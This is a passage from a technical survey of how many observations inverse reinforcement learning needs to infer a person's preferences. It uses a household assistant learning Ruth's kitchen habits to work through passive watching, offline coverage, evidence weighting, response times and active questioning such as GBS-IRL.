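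They therefore give the learner an easier task. For a given reward function, it estimates how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best achievable under that function. A small shortfall means that the reward function is compatible with the behaviour. With linear rewards, the learner can compute the value of the person's behaviour from d numbers, the average total of each feature over her trajectories. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, needs at most on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states, S. The demonstrations come from a fixed dataset, so passive observation is enough to achieve this bound. The learner still has to explore the environment, but the amount of exploration needed also depends on d instead of S.

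Lazzati and colleagues use an example to show what this easier task leaves unsettled. A person always chooses a muffin over a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and values the muffin at 1, the cake at 0.99 and the soup at −1. One candidate reward gives the cake 1, the muffin 0.99 and the soup −1, which is nearly right. Another gives the soup 1, the muffin 0.99 and the cake −1, which is badly wrong about both alternatives. Under each candidate, the muffin falls 0.01 short of the best option, so the learner accepts both candidates or neither.

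The number of candidate reward functions also affects exploration when there are no useful features. The bound for exploration loses its second factor of S if the learner only has to assess a few reward functions, but no algorithm can avoid that factor if the learner has to be ready for any reward function. Even when features are available, they may be inadequate. If no weighting of them can separate the actions a person takes from those she avoids, the only linear reward function that explains her behaviour is zero everywhere.

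Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the weights themselves. Their learner is given the environment and n complete trajectories, which it does not choose. They model the person as noisily optimal over whole trajectories. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. They show that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in deterministic environments when the person fits the model. The error measure gives more importance to differences that affect behaviour, so if noise and water use always rise together in Ruth's kitchen, the estimate can be wrong about each weight and still count as accurate, as long as their combined effect is right.

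A learner that only has to do as well as the person does not need to estimate the weights. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider one-step tasks and a finite list of N reward functions. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner needs on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator's value. For an arbitrary demonstrator, on the order of (log N)/ε² are enough, and the 1/ε² dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. These results extend to continuous rewards if N is the number of cells and the cells are small enough that moving a reward function to the centre of its cell changes every value by at most ε. Log N is then still roughly proportional to the number of features and does not depend on the number of possible situations.

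The extra factor of 1/ε arises when the demonstrator picks the better of two responses only slightly more often than the worse one, because the learner then needs many demonstrations to identify the better one. If the learner may offer both responses and receive credit for the better one, it does not need to identify which that is, and Chakraborty and Ma show that the number of demonstrations needed returns to order 1/ε for any demonstrator.

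### Priors and representations

Knowledge of other people can shrink the space further without removing any features. The ten weights in the earlier example needed 33 bits at an accuracy of 0.1. If studies of other households show that each weight lies within 0.2 of a typical value, two cells per weight are enough. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, or 10 bits, as many as for ten yes/no preferences. Like any prior that rules out candidates, this one works only if the truth is among those that remain, so Ruth's weights must also lie within 0.2 of the typical values.

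Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention that a pretrained model might supply the features instead of someone designing them by hand. But such a representation can have thousands of components. With 4,096 components and ε at 0.1, a learner that knows nothing about the weights starts with about 13,600 bits of uncertainty, compared with 332 bits for a separate reward in each of 100 states. The representation helps if there are many more situations than components, or if a prior already confines most of the weights to a narrow range.

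It also matters which situations the representation treats as alike. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected people's value judgments of actions described in text, covering ten aspects of values such as honesty and fairness. They also collected ratings of how similar the actions were from people and several language models. They then trained agents that chose among the actions and received the human judgments as rewards. Agents whose representations of similarity were closer to people's explored more safely and generalized better to new actions. This is plausibly because each judgment then gives the agent information about many other actions that people would judge the same way. An agent that groups actions differently from people can apply a judgment to actions that people would judge quite differently, and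 it then needs more observations to correct the mistake.

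## Why does passive watching take so many observations?

Most of what Ruth does in a day fits every candidate reward function equally well. For example, she fills the kettle before she boils it, as all 1,024 possible combinations of her ten preferences predict.

Ruth's action is informative only in a situation where the remaining candidates predict different actions. Bajgar and colleagues prove that while the learner's best policy still has a substantial chance of being wrong, there is at least one state where watching the person yields a guaranteed minimum of information. A passive learner has to wait for that state to come up, whereas a learner that picks its situations can go straight to it.

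### Waiting for ten preferences

Suppose Ruth has ten preferences and never makes a mistake. Suppose also that one situation in ten tests one of these preferences, and that each is tested equally often. Each preference is then tested once in 100 situations on average.

If an event has probability p at each observation, the average wait for it is 1/p observations. At the start, any test is new to the assistant, so the first one arrives after 10 observations on average. When k preferences are still unknown, a situation tests one of them with probability k/100, and the average wait is 100/k. Adding up the waits gives

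100/10 + 100/9 + … + 100/2 + 100/1 ≈ 293.

So the assistant needs about 293 observations on average to learn what it could have learned by asking ten questions. The first five preferences take only 65 of these, while the last one takes 100. The assistant needs about 525 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten.

With twenty preferences and the same share of telling situations, each preference comes up in one of every 200 situations. The sum becomes 200/20 + 200/19 + … + 200/1, or about 720 observations, compared with twenty questions.

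Most of the extra observations come from situations that test nothing, which multiply the number needed by ten. The rest come from tests of preferences that the assistant already knows. Covering ten preferences takes about 29 tests, and covering twenty takes about 72. For k preferences, the total number of observations grows roughly like 10 × k ln k. Since k is log₂|H|, the total grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of candidates. Passive watching is much slower than asking here, but mainly by a constant factor.

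Mistakes raise both numbers but lower the ratio between them. If Ruth picks the option she prefers only 90% of the time, the assistant gets any one preference wrong with probability at most 0.996^t after t observations (0.996 is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.6, where 0.6 is the value of ρ for a single test). By the union bound, about 1,320 observations are enough for a 95% chance of getting all ten right. By the same bound, 110 direct questions are enough, 11 for each preference. Passive watching now takes 12 times as many observations as direct questioning, rather than 29 times as many, because repeated tests of the same preference now give the assistant useful information.

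### When the telling situation is rare

Realistically, the ten preferences won't all come up equally often. The good china comes up only once in 1,000 situations, when Ruth's sister visits, so the assistant waits 1,000 observations on average for this preference alone. At ten observations a day, that is more than three months. There is a 37% chance that the visit still hasn't happened after 1,000 observations, and the assistant needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the chance stays the same each time, the expected wait after 1,000 observations without a visit is another 1,000.

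Rare situations can also change how fast the number of passive observations grows with |H|. Suppose one preference comes up in half of all situations, another in a quarter, another in an eighth, and so on. The tenth then comes up once in 1,024 situations, and seeing all ten takes about 1,200 observations on average. Adding an eleventh would double the number of candidates and roughly double the number of observations needed. The number of passive observations therefore grows in proportion to |H|, while the number of questions still grows with the logarithm of |H|.

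*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations may rarely include the risky situations in which people most want an AI system to be reliable. Ruth may never have a pan catch fire while the assistant is watching, and then the assistant would have no evidence about what she would want it to save first.

### Coverage in fixed datasets

The same waiting time appears in the theory of offline IRL, where the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study a person who always takes the same action in a given state. The number of her trajectories that is enough to learn what she does is, up to logarithmic factors,

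ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the rarest situation that her behaviour ever leads to. With p at 0.001 and δ at 5%, this is again about 3,000. The accuracy ε does not appear in the formula, because a single sighting shows what a consistent person does in that situation.

Often the learner will be used in situations that differ from those in the data. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this mismatch with a coverage coefficient, which researchers usually call a concentrability coefficient. One policy, which may be the person's own, generates the situations in the dataset, and the person supplies the action she would take in each. An evaluation policy determines where the learned reward functions have to be accurate. The coefficient is

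C* = (1/HS) Σ d_eval(s, a) / d_data(s, a).

The sum is over all H steps in an episode, all S states and all actions. Each d is the probability that its policy reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. C* is large if the evaluation policy often visits state-action pairs that are rare in the data.

For example, bedtime might be a single step with ten possible situations and one action in each. In the data, the dishwasher is running at bedtime on one night in 1,000, because Ruth starts it early. An assistant that starts it late would have it running on one night in ten, a ratio of 100. If the ratio for each of the other nine situations is about 0.9, C* is (100 + 9 × 0.9)/10, or about 10.8.

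For small ε, the number of episodes that is enough for Zhao and colleagues' algorithm is of order

H⁴SC* log N / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the covering number of the reward functions under consideration. They also prove that in the hardest problems any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² episodes. Both bounds are proportional to C*, so going from a coefficient of 1 to one of 10.8 makes the worst case about eleven times as expensive, whatever the algorithm does with the data. Much of this cost is for learning how actions change the state, as in the earlier bounds. But learning which actions the person takes also has a cost proportional to C* in the upper bound, unless the data include enough of her own behaviour.

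C* is infinite if the evaluation policy reaches a situation that never occurs in the data. For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a stricter coefficient, which takes the largest ratio instead of the average. It reports that when this coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an offline learner inherits its coverage from the data, whereas a learner that explores can create its own. Zhao and colleagues' bound for a learner that explores has the number of actions A in place of C*.

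When the data are Ruth's own trajectories and the evaluation policy is also hers, C* is 1. This is consistent with the long wait for the good china, because the error in these bounds is an average over the situations that the evaluation policy visits. As with the prediction bound, the assistant can reach the required accuracy without learning anything about the china.

The same caution applies to the fast rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for learning feature weights from n trajectories. Unlike earlier results on recovering the weights, theirs doesn't require the data to cover every state. But their error measure emphasises differences that affect behaviour, so it can be small even when the estimated weight of a rare feature is far off. In a one-step version of their model, the ordinary squared error in the weight of a feature that matters on one evening in 1,000 is roughly 1,000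 times that for a similar feature that matters every evening. The fast rate also applies only once n exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the hardest weights to identify have less effect on behaviour.

Even with unlimited data, a learner that sees only Ruth's own actions doesn't see where her other options would have led. Lazzati and colleagues show that such a learner cannot determine the full set of reward functions compatible with her behaviour. Their method instead identifies the reward functions that are compatible wherever the untried actions would have led, and those that are compatible for at least one possible set of outcomes.

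Lazzati and colleagues prove that with only the person's own trajectories, every reward function that is certain to be compatible with her behavior gives her chosen action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. This excludes explanations in which she gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, such as Ruth's reason for leaving a pan to soak. The assistant can't be sure that this explanation fits unless it knows what tomorrow would have been like if she had scrubbed the pan. They conclude that this restriction brings IRL closer to imitation. Data from someone who tries other actions can remove the restriction.

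### Is equal weighting to blame?

One explanation for the slowness is that the learner treats every action alike, so that a thousand filled kettles drown out the one evening with the good china. This is wrong for a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly with the right model of the person. For two candidates r and r′ and actions y₁, …, y_t, the rule gives

log₂ [P(r | y) / P(r′ | y)] = log₂ [P(r) / P(r′)] + Σ log₂ [P(yᵢ | r) / P(yᵢ | r′)].

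The sum consists of the actions' log-likelihood ratios. If both candidates predict an action equally well, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If Ruth is right 90% of the time and an action tests a preference on which the candidates differ, it adds log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits in favour of one of them. Of 293 observations, about 264 test no such preference, so deleting them would not change the posterior.

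The likelihoods therefore already weight each action correctly. If the assistant counted an action with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 twice, it would have odds of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and it would be too confident. Ignoring weak evidence is also a mistake, since seventy actions with a ratio of only 1.01 each multiply to a ratio of about 2.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no estimator can separate two reward functions that give the data the same distribution, so a better weighting can't either. When people deliberately choose informative demonstrations, the correct likelihood changes, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) obtains a narrower posterior by changing the likelihood to account for that choice.

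### Where equal weighting does harm

Many learners do not compute the exact posterior, and some use likelihoods that don't match how the person behaves. In these cases, equal weighting can make their reward estimates much worse.

A common shortcut is to fit a single reward function by its average error. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) describe a natural version of this in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, though they use a different method themselves. The learner maximizes the average log-likelihood of the observed actions minus a penalty on the reward function, which may, for example, favour simpler functions. Suppose one candidate includes a term for the good china and predicts Ruth's choice with 90% reliability when her sister visits, while a simpler one leaves the term out and predicts 50–50. Each visit then favours the fuller candidate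 by 0.53 bits on average. If the sister visits once in every 1,000 observations, that is 0.00053 bits per observation. If the penalty for the extra term is fixed at 0.001 bits, the learner will tend to leave the term out however long it watches, because the average advantage does not grow with more observations.

A Bayesian learner adds up the evidence instead of averaging it. Even starting from odds of 1,000 to 1 against the extra term, it overcomes them after about 19 visits, or 19,000 observations. A penalty inversely proportional to the number of observations would have the same effect, because it would act like a prior.

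*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that when a learner tries to match how often each feature appears in the demonstrations, it will typically assign higher rewards to states that appear more often. Such a learner could infer that Ruth likes standing on the kitchen floor because she crosses it many times a day. In the paper's method, people mark the critical states and provide extra demonstrations around them when the learner struggles.

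Using one rationality coefficient, β, for easy and hard choices also makes a learner give too little weight to the easy ones and too much to the hard ones. Suppose Ruth picks the option she prefers 99% of the time when the choice is easy, but only 60% of the time when she has to compare many details. If nine in ten choices are easy, she picks her preferred option about 95% of the time overall. If the reward gap is the same in every choice, a learner that fits a single β will treat each one as about 95% reliable and give it a likelihood ratio of about 19. The correct ratio is 99 for an easy choice and 1.5 for a hard one.

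Using a single β can reverse the conclusion. If one easy choice points to "quiet" and two hard ones point to "tidy", the correct odds are 99/(1.5 × 1.5), or 44 to 1 in favour of "quiet". A learner with a single β gives all three choices equal weight and gets 19 to 1 in favour of "tidy". Belomestny and colleagues use one coefficient throughout, as do Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Giving each situation its own β does not fully solve the problem, because a 60–40 split could also mean that Ruth barely minds which option she gets.

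Habits can also make a learner overconfident. Suppose Ruth eats porridge thirty mornings in a row, and the probability of her doing so on any one morning is two-thirds under one candidate reward function and one-third under another. A learner that counts each breakfast as independent evidence multiplies thirty ratios of 2 and gets odds of 2³⁰, more than a billion to one. If Ruth chose porridge on the first morning and then repeated it out of habit, the correct odds are 2 to 1.

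Her behavior may be somewhere in between. Suppose she makes a fresh choice on one morning in ten and otherwise repeats what she had the day before. The probability of another porridge breakfast is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 29/30 under the first candidate and 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 28/30 under the second. After thirty porridge breakfasts, the odds in favor of the first are 2 × (29/28)²⁹, or about 5.5 to 1.

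Belomestny and colleagues allow for some dependence between observations by modeling demonstrations as a Markov chain, in which each state depends on the previous state and action. But the person in their model still makes a fresh choice every time she acts, so Ruth's thirty breakfasts would count separately unless the state included what she ate the day before.

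## Does it help to weight observed actions by how much they reveal?

Suppose the assistant wants to know whether Ruth prefers mugs on hooks or on a shelf, and it starts out considering the two equally likely. Half of her relevant actions match her preference 90% of the time, because she has time to think, and the other half match it only 60% of the time, because she is in a hurry. The assistant can tell which actions are hurried.

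By Bayes' rule, each unhurried action multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each hurried one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which an unhurried action counts for ln 9 = 2.20 and a hurried one for ln 1.5 = 0.41. One unhurried action outweighs five hurried ones that point the other way. No other weights give a lower error rate.

A learner that gives every action one vote ignores the difference between the two kinds. For this learner, each action is simply right 75% of the time. The overlap measure ρ from the union-bound argument shows what this costs:

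- With equal votes, ρ = 2√(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.866.
- With the correct weights, ρ is the average of 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 and 2√(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.98, which is 0.790.

The probability of a wrong conclusion after t actions is at most ρ^t, where ρ is 0.790 with the correct weights and 0.866 with equal votes. Over long runs, the probability falls at that rate. The equal-vote learner therefore needs about 1.6 times as many observations to reach the same error rate (ln(1/0.790)/ln(1/0.866) = 0.236/0.144). The bound falls below 1% after 20 observations with the correct weights and 33 with equal votes.

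The ratio stays about the same when there are more candidates. If any two candidates disagree about half of Ruth's actions, these numbers are enough for a 95% chance of finding the right one:

| Candidates | Correct weights | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90 | 144 |
| 1,048,576 | 152 | 244 |
| about 1.07 billion | 215 | 344 |

Both columns grow with the logarithm of |H|. Weighting changes the constant in front of the logarithm and leaves the growth as it was.

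The weights do not have to be precise. Counting unhurried actions twice and hurried ones once takes only 13% more observations than the best weights, and ignoring the hurried actions takes 6% more. Ignoring the unhurried actions by mistake would take 23 times as many.

The constant can be much larger than 1.6 if most actions are noise. If one action in 100 is 90% reliable and the rest are random, a learner that weights all actions equally needs about 125 times as many observations as one that uses the correct weights. A learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly already uses these weights, so only learners that approximate it or have the wrong reliabilities can gain from the change.

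### Reliability that varies with the situation

Usually nobody tells the assistant which actions are reliable. Under the noisy-choice model, an action that separates two candidates with opposite reward gaps of size g has a weight of βg. If the gap is the same everywhere, finding the right weights means finding the right β for each situation.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single coefficient β with a function of the state, β(s). The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to

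exp(−Σ β(s) × c(s)),

where c(s) is the cost of a state, or its reward with the sign reversed, and the sum runs over the states on the trajectory. Both β(s) and c(s) are weighted sums of features of the state, and the learner estimates both sets of weights together.

Only the product of β and c appears in the formula, so, as Lerner notes, we cannot tell carelessness from indifference from one person's data. The method therefore needs several people who share a reward function but differ in where they are skilled. Assuming a shared reward function is reasonable when an experimenter gives everyone the same goal, but much less so in a kitchen, where the aim is to learn Ruth's own preferences.

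The evidence for the method is also thin. In a small grid world with simulated demonstrators, the learner recovered the weights that had generated the behaviour. Lerner planned comparisons on data from 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked but did not carry them out. The paper also describes an earlier method, from 2022, that estimates each demonstrator's expertise in each state. It earned more reward than leading imitation algorithms in grid worlds, robot manipulation and chess endgames, but that result measures how well it acted, not how many observations it takes to learn a reward function.

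### Options that are nearly the same

An action can also get the wrong weight because of the other options the learner lists. Suppose Ruth can hang a mug on one free hook or put it on any of three spots on a shelf, and she likes the hook and the shelf equally. The three spots are practically one option, but the noisy-choice model treats them as three, so it predicts that she will use the hook only 25% of the time.

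This distorts what the assistant learns. For example, the hook might be worth 1 more than the shelf under one candidate and 1 less under a second. If Ruth uses the hook, the noisy-choice model with β = 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 4.4 in favour of the first candidate, but if she uses the shelf, the ratio in favour of the second is only 1.7. Treating the shelf as a single option would make both ratios 2.7.

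*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by dividing each option's exponentiated reward by the number of options similar to it. For continuous movements, such as the path of a robot arm, the similarity between two trajectories decreases smoothly as the distance between their features grows.

In a test with people recruited online, each person picked a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The noisy-choice model predicted the share going left would drop to 23%, and LESS predicted it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the noisy-choice prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With 37 people, though, the true share could be well below 47.5%.

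A better description of people should improve inference, but only if people do choose this way. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that each inference method did better on the demonstrations that its own model had generated.

They then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because nobody knew these people's true reward functions, the researchers measured consistency instead. They repeated each inference with ten random samples of alternative trajectories and compared the results. With a single demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, LESS was more consistent on the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop. With larger samples, the difference disappeared.

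When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent than LESS. They attribute this to a few demonstrations with unusual features, which have few similar alternatives and so dominate the standard inference regardless of the sample. The inferred reward therefore varies little, but it will be consistently wrong if those few demonstrations are misleading.

### How long the person takes to choose

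If Ruth hangs one mug on its hook without pausing but hesitates over where to put another, the assistant can record the hesitation without any extra effort from her. Response times can show how strong a preference is, which a single choice does not.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap r. With the threshold at 1, the person picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) and takes tanh(r)/r units of time on average to decide. The choices alone follow the usual noisy-choice formula with β = 2.

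Response times are most useful when the gap r is large. At r = 3 the person picks the worse option about once in 400 choices, and at r = 4 about once in 3,000, so it takes a great many choices to tell these gaps apart. The average response time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward functions, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the learner also uses response times. For one comparison repeated many times, their formulas imply that learning from choices alone takes 1.8 times as many observations as learning from choices and response times at r = 1, and 186 times as many at r = 4.

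This still improves only the constant factor in the number of observations needed, and it helps with learning how much Ruth prefers something. If two candidate reward functions predict equally strong preferences in opposite directions, they also predict the same response times, so timing her doesn't help tell them apart. Response times can also separate reliable choices from unreliable ones, but only roughly. In the model, choices that are 90% reliable take 0.73 units on average and choices that are 60% reliable take 0.99, but individual times vary so much that one quick choice is weak evidence of reliability.

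The result covers passive data, with comparisons drawn at random from an unknown distribution. In an earlier method, from *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), the learner selected the comparisons. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the diffusion model is right and that one reward function fits everyone in the data. They also have to subtract the time a person needs to take in the options, which can depend on the length of a text. Their estimator limits the effect of errors in this correction, and in their tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data it did better than using choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also learns preference strength from response times, describes the relationship between the two as complex. A pause can also have an unrelated cause, such as a phone call.

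### Surprising actions and informative actions

Surprising actions don't always deserve the most weight. Suppose Ruth puts a wooden spoon in the freezer, probably because she is distracted, and this action has a probability of 0.1% under every candidate reward function. Its surprise is −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits, but it provides no evidence about which candidate is correct because it is equally likely under all of them.

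Even when the candidates differ, the chance of a slip limits how much the assistant can learn from one action. Suppose the assistant has odds of 1,000 to 1 that Ruth is "quiet", and then she starts the dishwasher at midnight. "Tidy" gives this a probability of 99.9% and "quiet" only 0.1%. If the assistant takes the action at face value, the likelihood ratio is 999 and the odds fall to about even. But if on one night in twenty she presses start or leaves it at random, the probabilities become 97.4% and 2.6%, the ratio falls to about 38, and the odds remain at 27 to 1 in favour of "quiet". An assistant that gave surprising actions extra weight would therefore adjust in the wrong direction, and most strongly on the nights when she slipped.

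People seem to make this distinction without being taught it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made between bags of candy, with up to five kinds of candy involved. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular candy, X. For about half the students, the bags held electric shocks instead, and the question was how well the person tolerated shock X.

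Choosing a bag with only candy X over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence that a person likes X, while choosing X and three other candies over a single candy is weak evidence, since nearly anyone would. The researchers' model started with the same prior for every candy, applied the noisy-choice formula and Bayes' rule, and ranked the choices by the resulting estimate of how much the person liked X. The researchers compared it with two partial versions, one that ranked the choices only by how surprising they were and another that ranked them only by how probable they would be if X were the favourite.

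| What the ranking uses | Rank correlation with people, candy | Rank correlation with people, shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian estimate | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Surprise only | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Probability if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |

Surprise fails in cases such as a choice among four bags that all contain X. A random chooser would take any given bag only a quarter of the time, so the choice is fairly surprising, but it can't reveal a preference for X. The students ranked this choice near the bottom. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), an earlier report of the same task, the full model's ranks for candy were off by 2.3 places on average, while ranks based on surprise were off by 7.0.

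The case is weaker for shocks. The researchers built an alternative model from ten surface features, such as the number of candies or shocks in the chosen bag. On choices not used for fitting, the best version of this model reached 0.85 for candy and 0.88 for shocks, close to the Bayesian model's 0.90. A single feature described 21 of the 39 students in the shock condition better than the Bayesian model did.

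A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case where two simple rules conflict. One person took X together with another candy and passed up more candies, while the other took only X and passed up fewer. Participants on average thought the second person liked X more, as the Bayesian model predicts. In a third experiment, participants did not expect people always to choose what was best for them, so they apparently allow for mistakes. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that a simple choice model of the same type matched children's inferences in several experiments, so children may reason similarly.

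These experiments test whether people can judge how much a choice reveals when they see all the options. They do not show how well people combine hundreds of choices, as the assistant has to.

### Decisions made under uncertainty

Better weights cannot help if none of the observed actions distinguishes between the candidate reward functions, so the situations in the passive data also matter. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that a person's uncertainty makes her preferences easier to infer for a simple class of yes/no decisions.

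Suppose Ruth finds some leftover chicken and thinks it has gone bad with probability q. Her loss is c if she throws away good chicken and 1 − c if she keeps bad chicken. The expected loss is (1 − q)c from throwing it away and q(1 − c) from keeping it, so she does best to throw it away whenever q is at least c. If she keeps chicken that is 8% likely to be bad and throws it away at 12%, the assistant knows that c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. It would have learned nothing about c from watching her with obviously fresh or obviously rotten chicken, because everybody keeps the first and throws away the second.

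To find c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of decisions near her threshold. With ε and δ at 0.05 and values of q spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 74 decisions. If nine out of ten decisions are obvious, p_c is 0.1 and the number rises to 738. If all of them are obvious, no number is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no cleverer analysis of the same data could do much better.

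The bound assumes that Ruth minimizes her expected cost exactly and that the assistant knows the probabilities she faces. If she thinks chicken spoils sooner than it does, the assistant will mistake her belief for caution. If she ignores some evidence, such as the date on the label, the same number of decisions is enough as long as the assistant knows what she ignores. If it doesn't know, the bound grows with 1/ε² and needs further technical conditions. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not follow expected-cost reasoning at all.

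### People who are still learning the task

A beginner's behaviour can reveal more than an expert's. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, illustrate this with two actions, one of which produces an apple and the other a banana, except that with some probability the outcomes are swapped. If that probability is one half, the choice of action makes no difference, and someone who knows this chooses at random regardless of which fruit she prefers. But if a beginner who doesn't know this gets a banana and then tries the other action, she probably wanted an apple.

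They also built an environment with four reward functions under which an expert behaves identically. The learner learned nothing from 500 trajectories of a simulated expert, but it could identify the true reward function almost with certainty by watching a fairly reliable simulated beginner. Switching from the expert to the beginner lowers ρ from exactly 1 to below 1, which is more than an improvement in the constant.

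Beginners reveal more than experts in some settings and less in others. In a grid world with 25 candidate reward functions, the beginner revealed more than the expert at β = 2 and less at β = 10. In randomly generated environments, the beginner's trajectories each carried less information than the expert's but carried more in total. Giles and Chan explain that an expert repeatedly gives a very informative answer to one question, while a beginner gives vaguer answers to many.

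The learner also has to know that it is watching a beginner. When it mistook a beginner for an expert in the grid world, or an expert for a beginner, the probability it gave the true reward function barely rose from its initial 4% after 181 trajectories. Getting only the details of the learning process wrong usually did much less harm. Letting people practise before recording them therefore loses the information in their early attempts, but makes the standard model, which assumes that the person has stopped learning, more accurate. These demonstrators were all simulated and learned by known rules, whereas nobody knows the rules by which a person like Ruth learns to use a new coffee machine.

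## How much does a learner save by choosing which situations to ask about?

Suppose Ruth doesn't mind a running dishwasher early in the evening, but does mind it after a certain time between eight o'clock and midnight. The assistant has to find this time to the minute, and Ruth always answers correctly. If it can ask about any time, it starts with ten o'clock, and her answer rules out two of the four hours. Then it asks about the middle of the remaining two hours, and so on. Eight questions are enough, because 2⁸ = 256 is more than the 240 minutes in the four hours.

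A passive learner gets the same kind of answer, but about times that come up at random. The threshold lies between the latest time she didn't mind and the earliest time she did. After t evenings, the average gap between those two times is about 2/t of the four hours, so the passive learner needs about 480 evenings to narrow it to a minute. Halving the gap again takes the passive learner another 480 evenings, while a learner that chooses its questions needs only one more. If ε is the accuracy as a fraction of the range, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples or log₂(1/ε) chosen ones.

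Choosing which situations to ask about slows the growth in the number of observations needed, whereas better weighting only reduced it by a constant factor. The saving is possible because one answer implies many others. If Ruth doesn't mind the noise at ten, for example, she doesn't mind it at nine either.

### Binary search over reward functions

Melo and Lopes extend this idea from times of day to reward functions with an algorithm they call GBS-IRL (generalized binary search for IRL). Before asking anything, the learner works out which action each candidate reward function recommends in each state. It then repeats four steps:

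1. Add up, for each state, the posterior probability of the candidates that recommend each action.
2. Find the state where the most popular action has the least support.
3. Ask the person what she would do there.
4. Raise the probability of the candidates that recommended her answer, lower that of the others, and rescale.

The algorithm gives each state a score W that measures support for the most popular action. For each action, a candidate adds its probability to the total if it recommends that action and subtracts it otherwise, and W is the highest total. If candidates with a combined probability of q recommend the most popular action, W is 2q − 1. It is 1 when all the candidates agree and 0 when two actions each have half the support.

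Take the three candidates from the first night, "tidy", "quiet" and "thrifty". After seeing Ruth wait with a half-full machine at ten, the assistant gave them probabilities of 7%, 42% and 51%. These are the scores for four questions it could ask next:

| Situation | Candidates that would start the machine | Support for the most popular action | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half full at ten at night | Tidy | 93% (wait) | 0.86 |
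| Full at ten at night | Tidy, thrifty | 58% (start) | 0.16 |
| Half full at noon | Tidy, quiet | 51% (wait) | 0.02 |
| Full at noon | All three | 100% (start) | 1.00 |

The assistant asks about the half-full machine at noon. If Ruth says she would start it, and her answers are right 90% of the time, the probability of "quiet" rises to 77% and that of "tidy" to 13%, while that of "thrifty" falls to 10%. The next question is about a full machine at ten at night, for which "quiet" predicts a different answer from the other two.

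GBS-IRL makes one exception to this rule. When two states differ under only one candidate, and the learner confidently predicts a different action in each, it asks about one of the two at random. In the search for Ruth's threshold, this happens when a large share of the probability rests on one minute, and the learner checks just before or just after it.

### What the guarantee depends on

Melo and Lopes prove that after t questions the probability of naming the wrong candidate is at most |H|(1 − λ)^t. It is therefore at most δ once

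t ≥ (1/λ) ln(|H|/δ).

This has the same form as the union bound for independent observations. The number λ combines the noise in the answers with how evenly the questions can split the candidates:

λ = η × min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4}.

The noise term η depends on how often Ruth answers wrongly and on how often the learner assumes she does. For two actions and a true error rate of 10%, η reaches its highest value, 0.4, if the learner assumes an error rate of 25%. If the learner assumes exactly 10%, η is zero and the theorem gives no rate, because the proof requires the learner to overestimate the noise.

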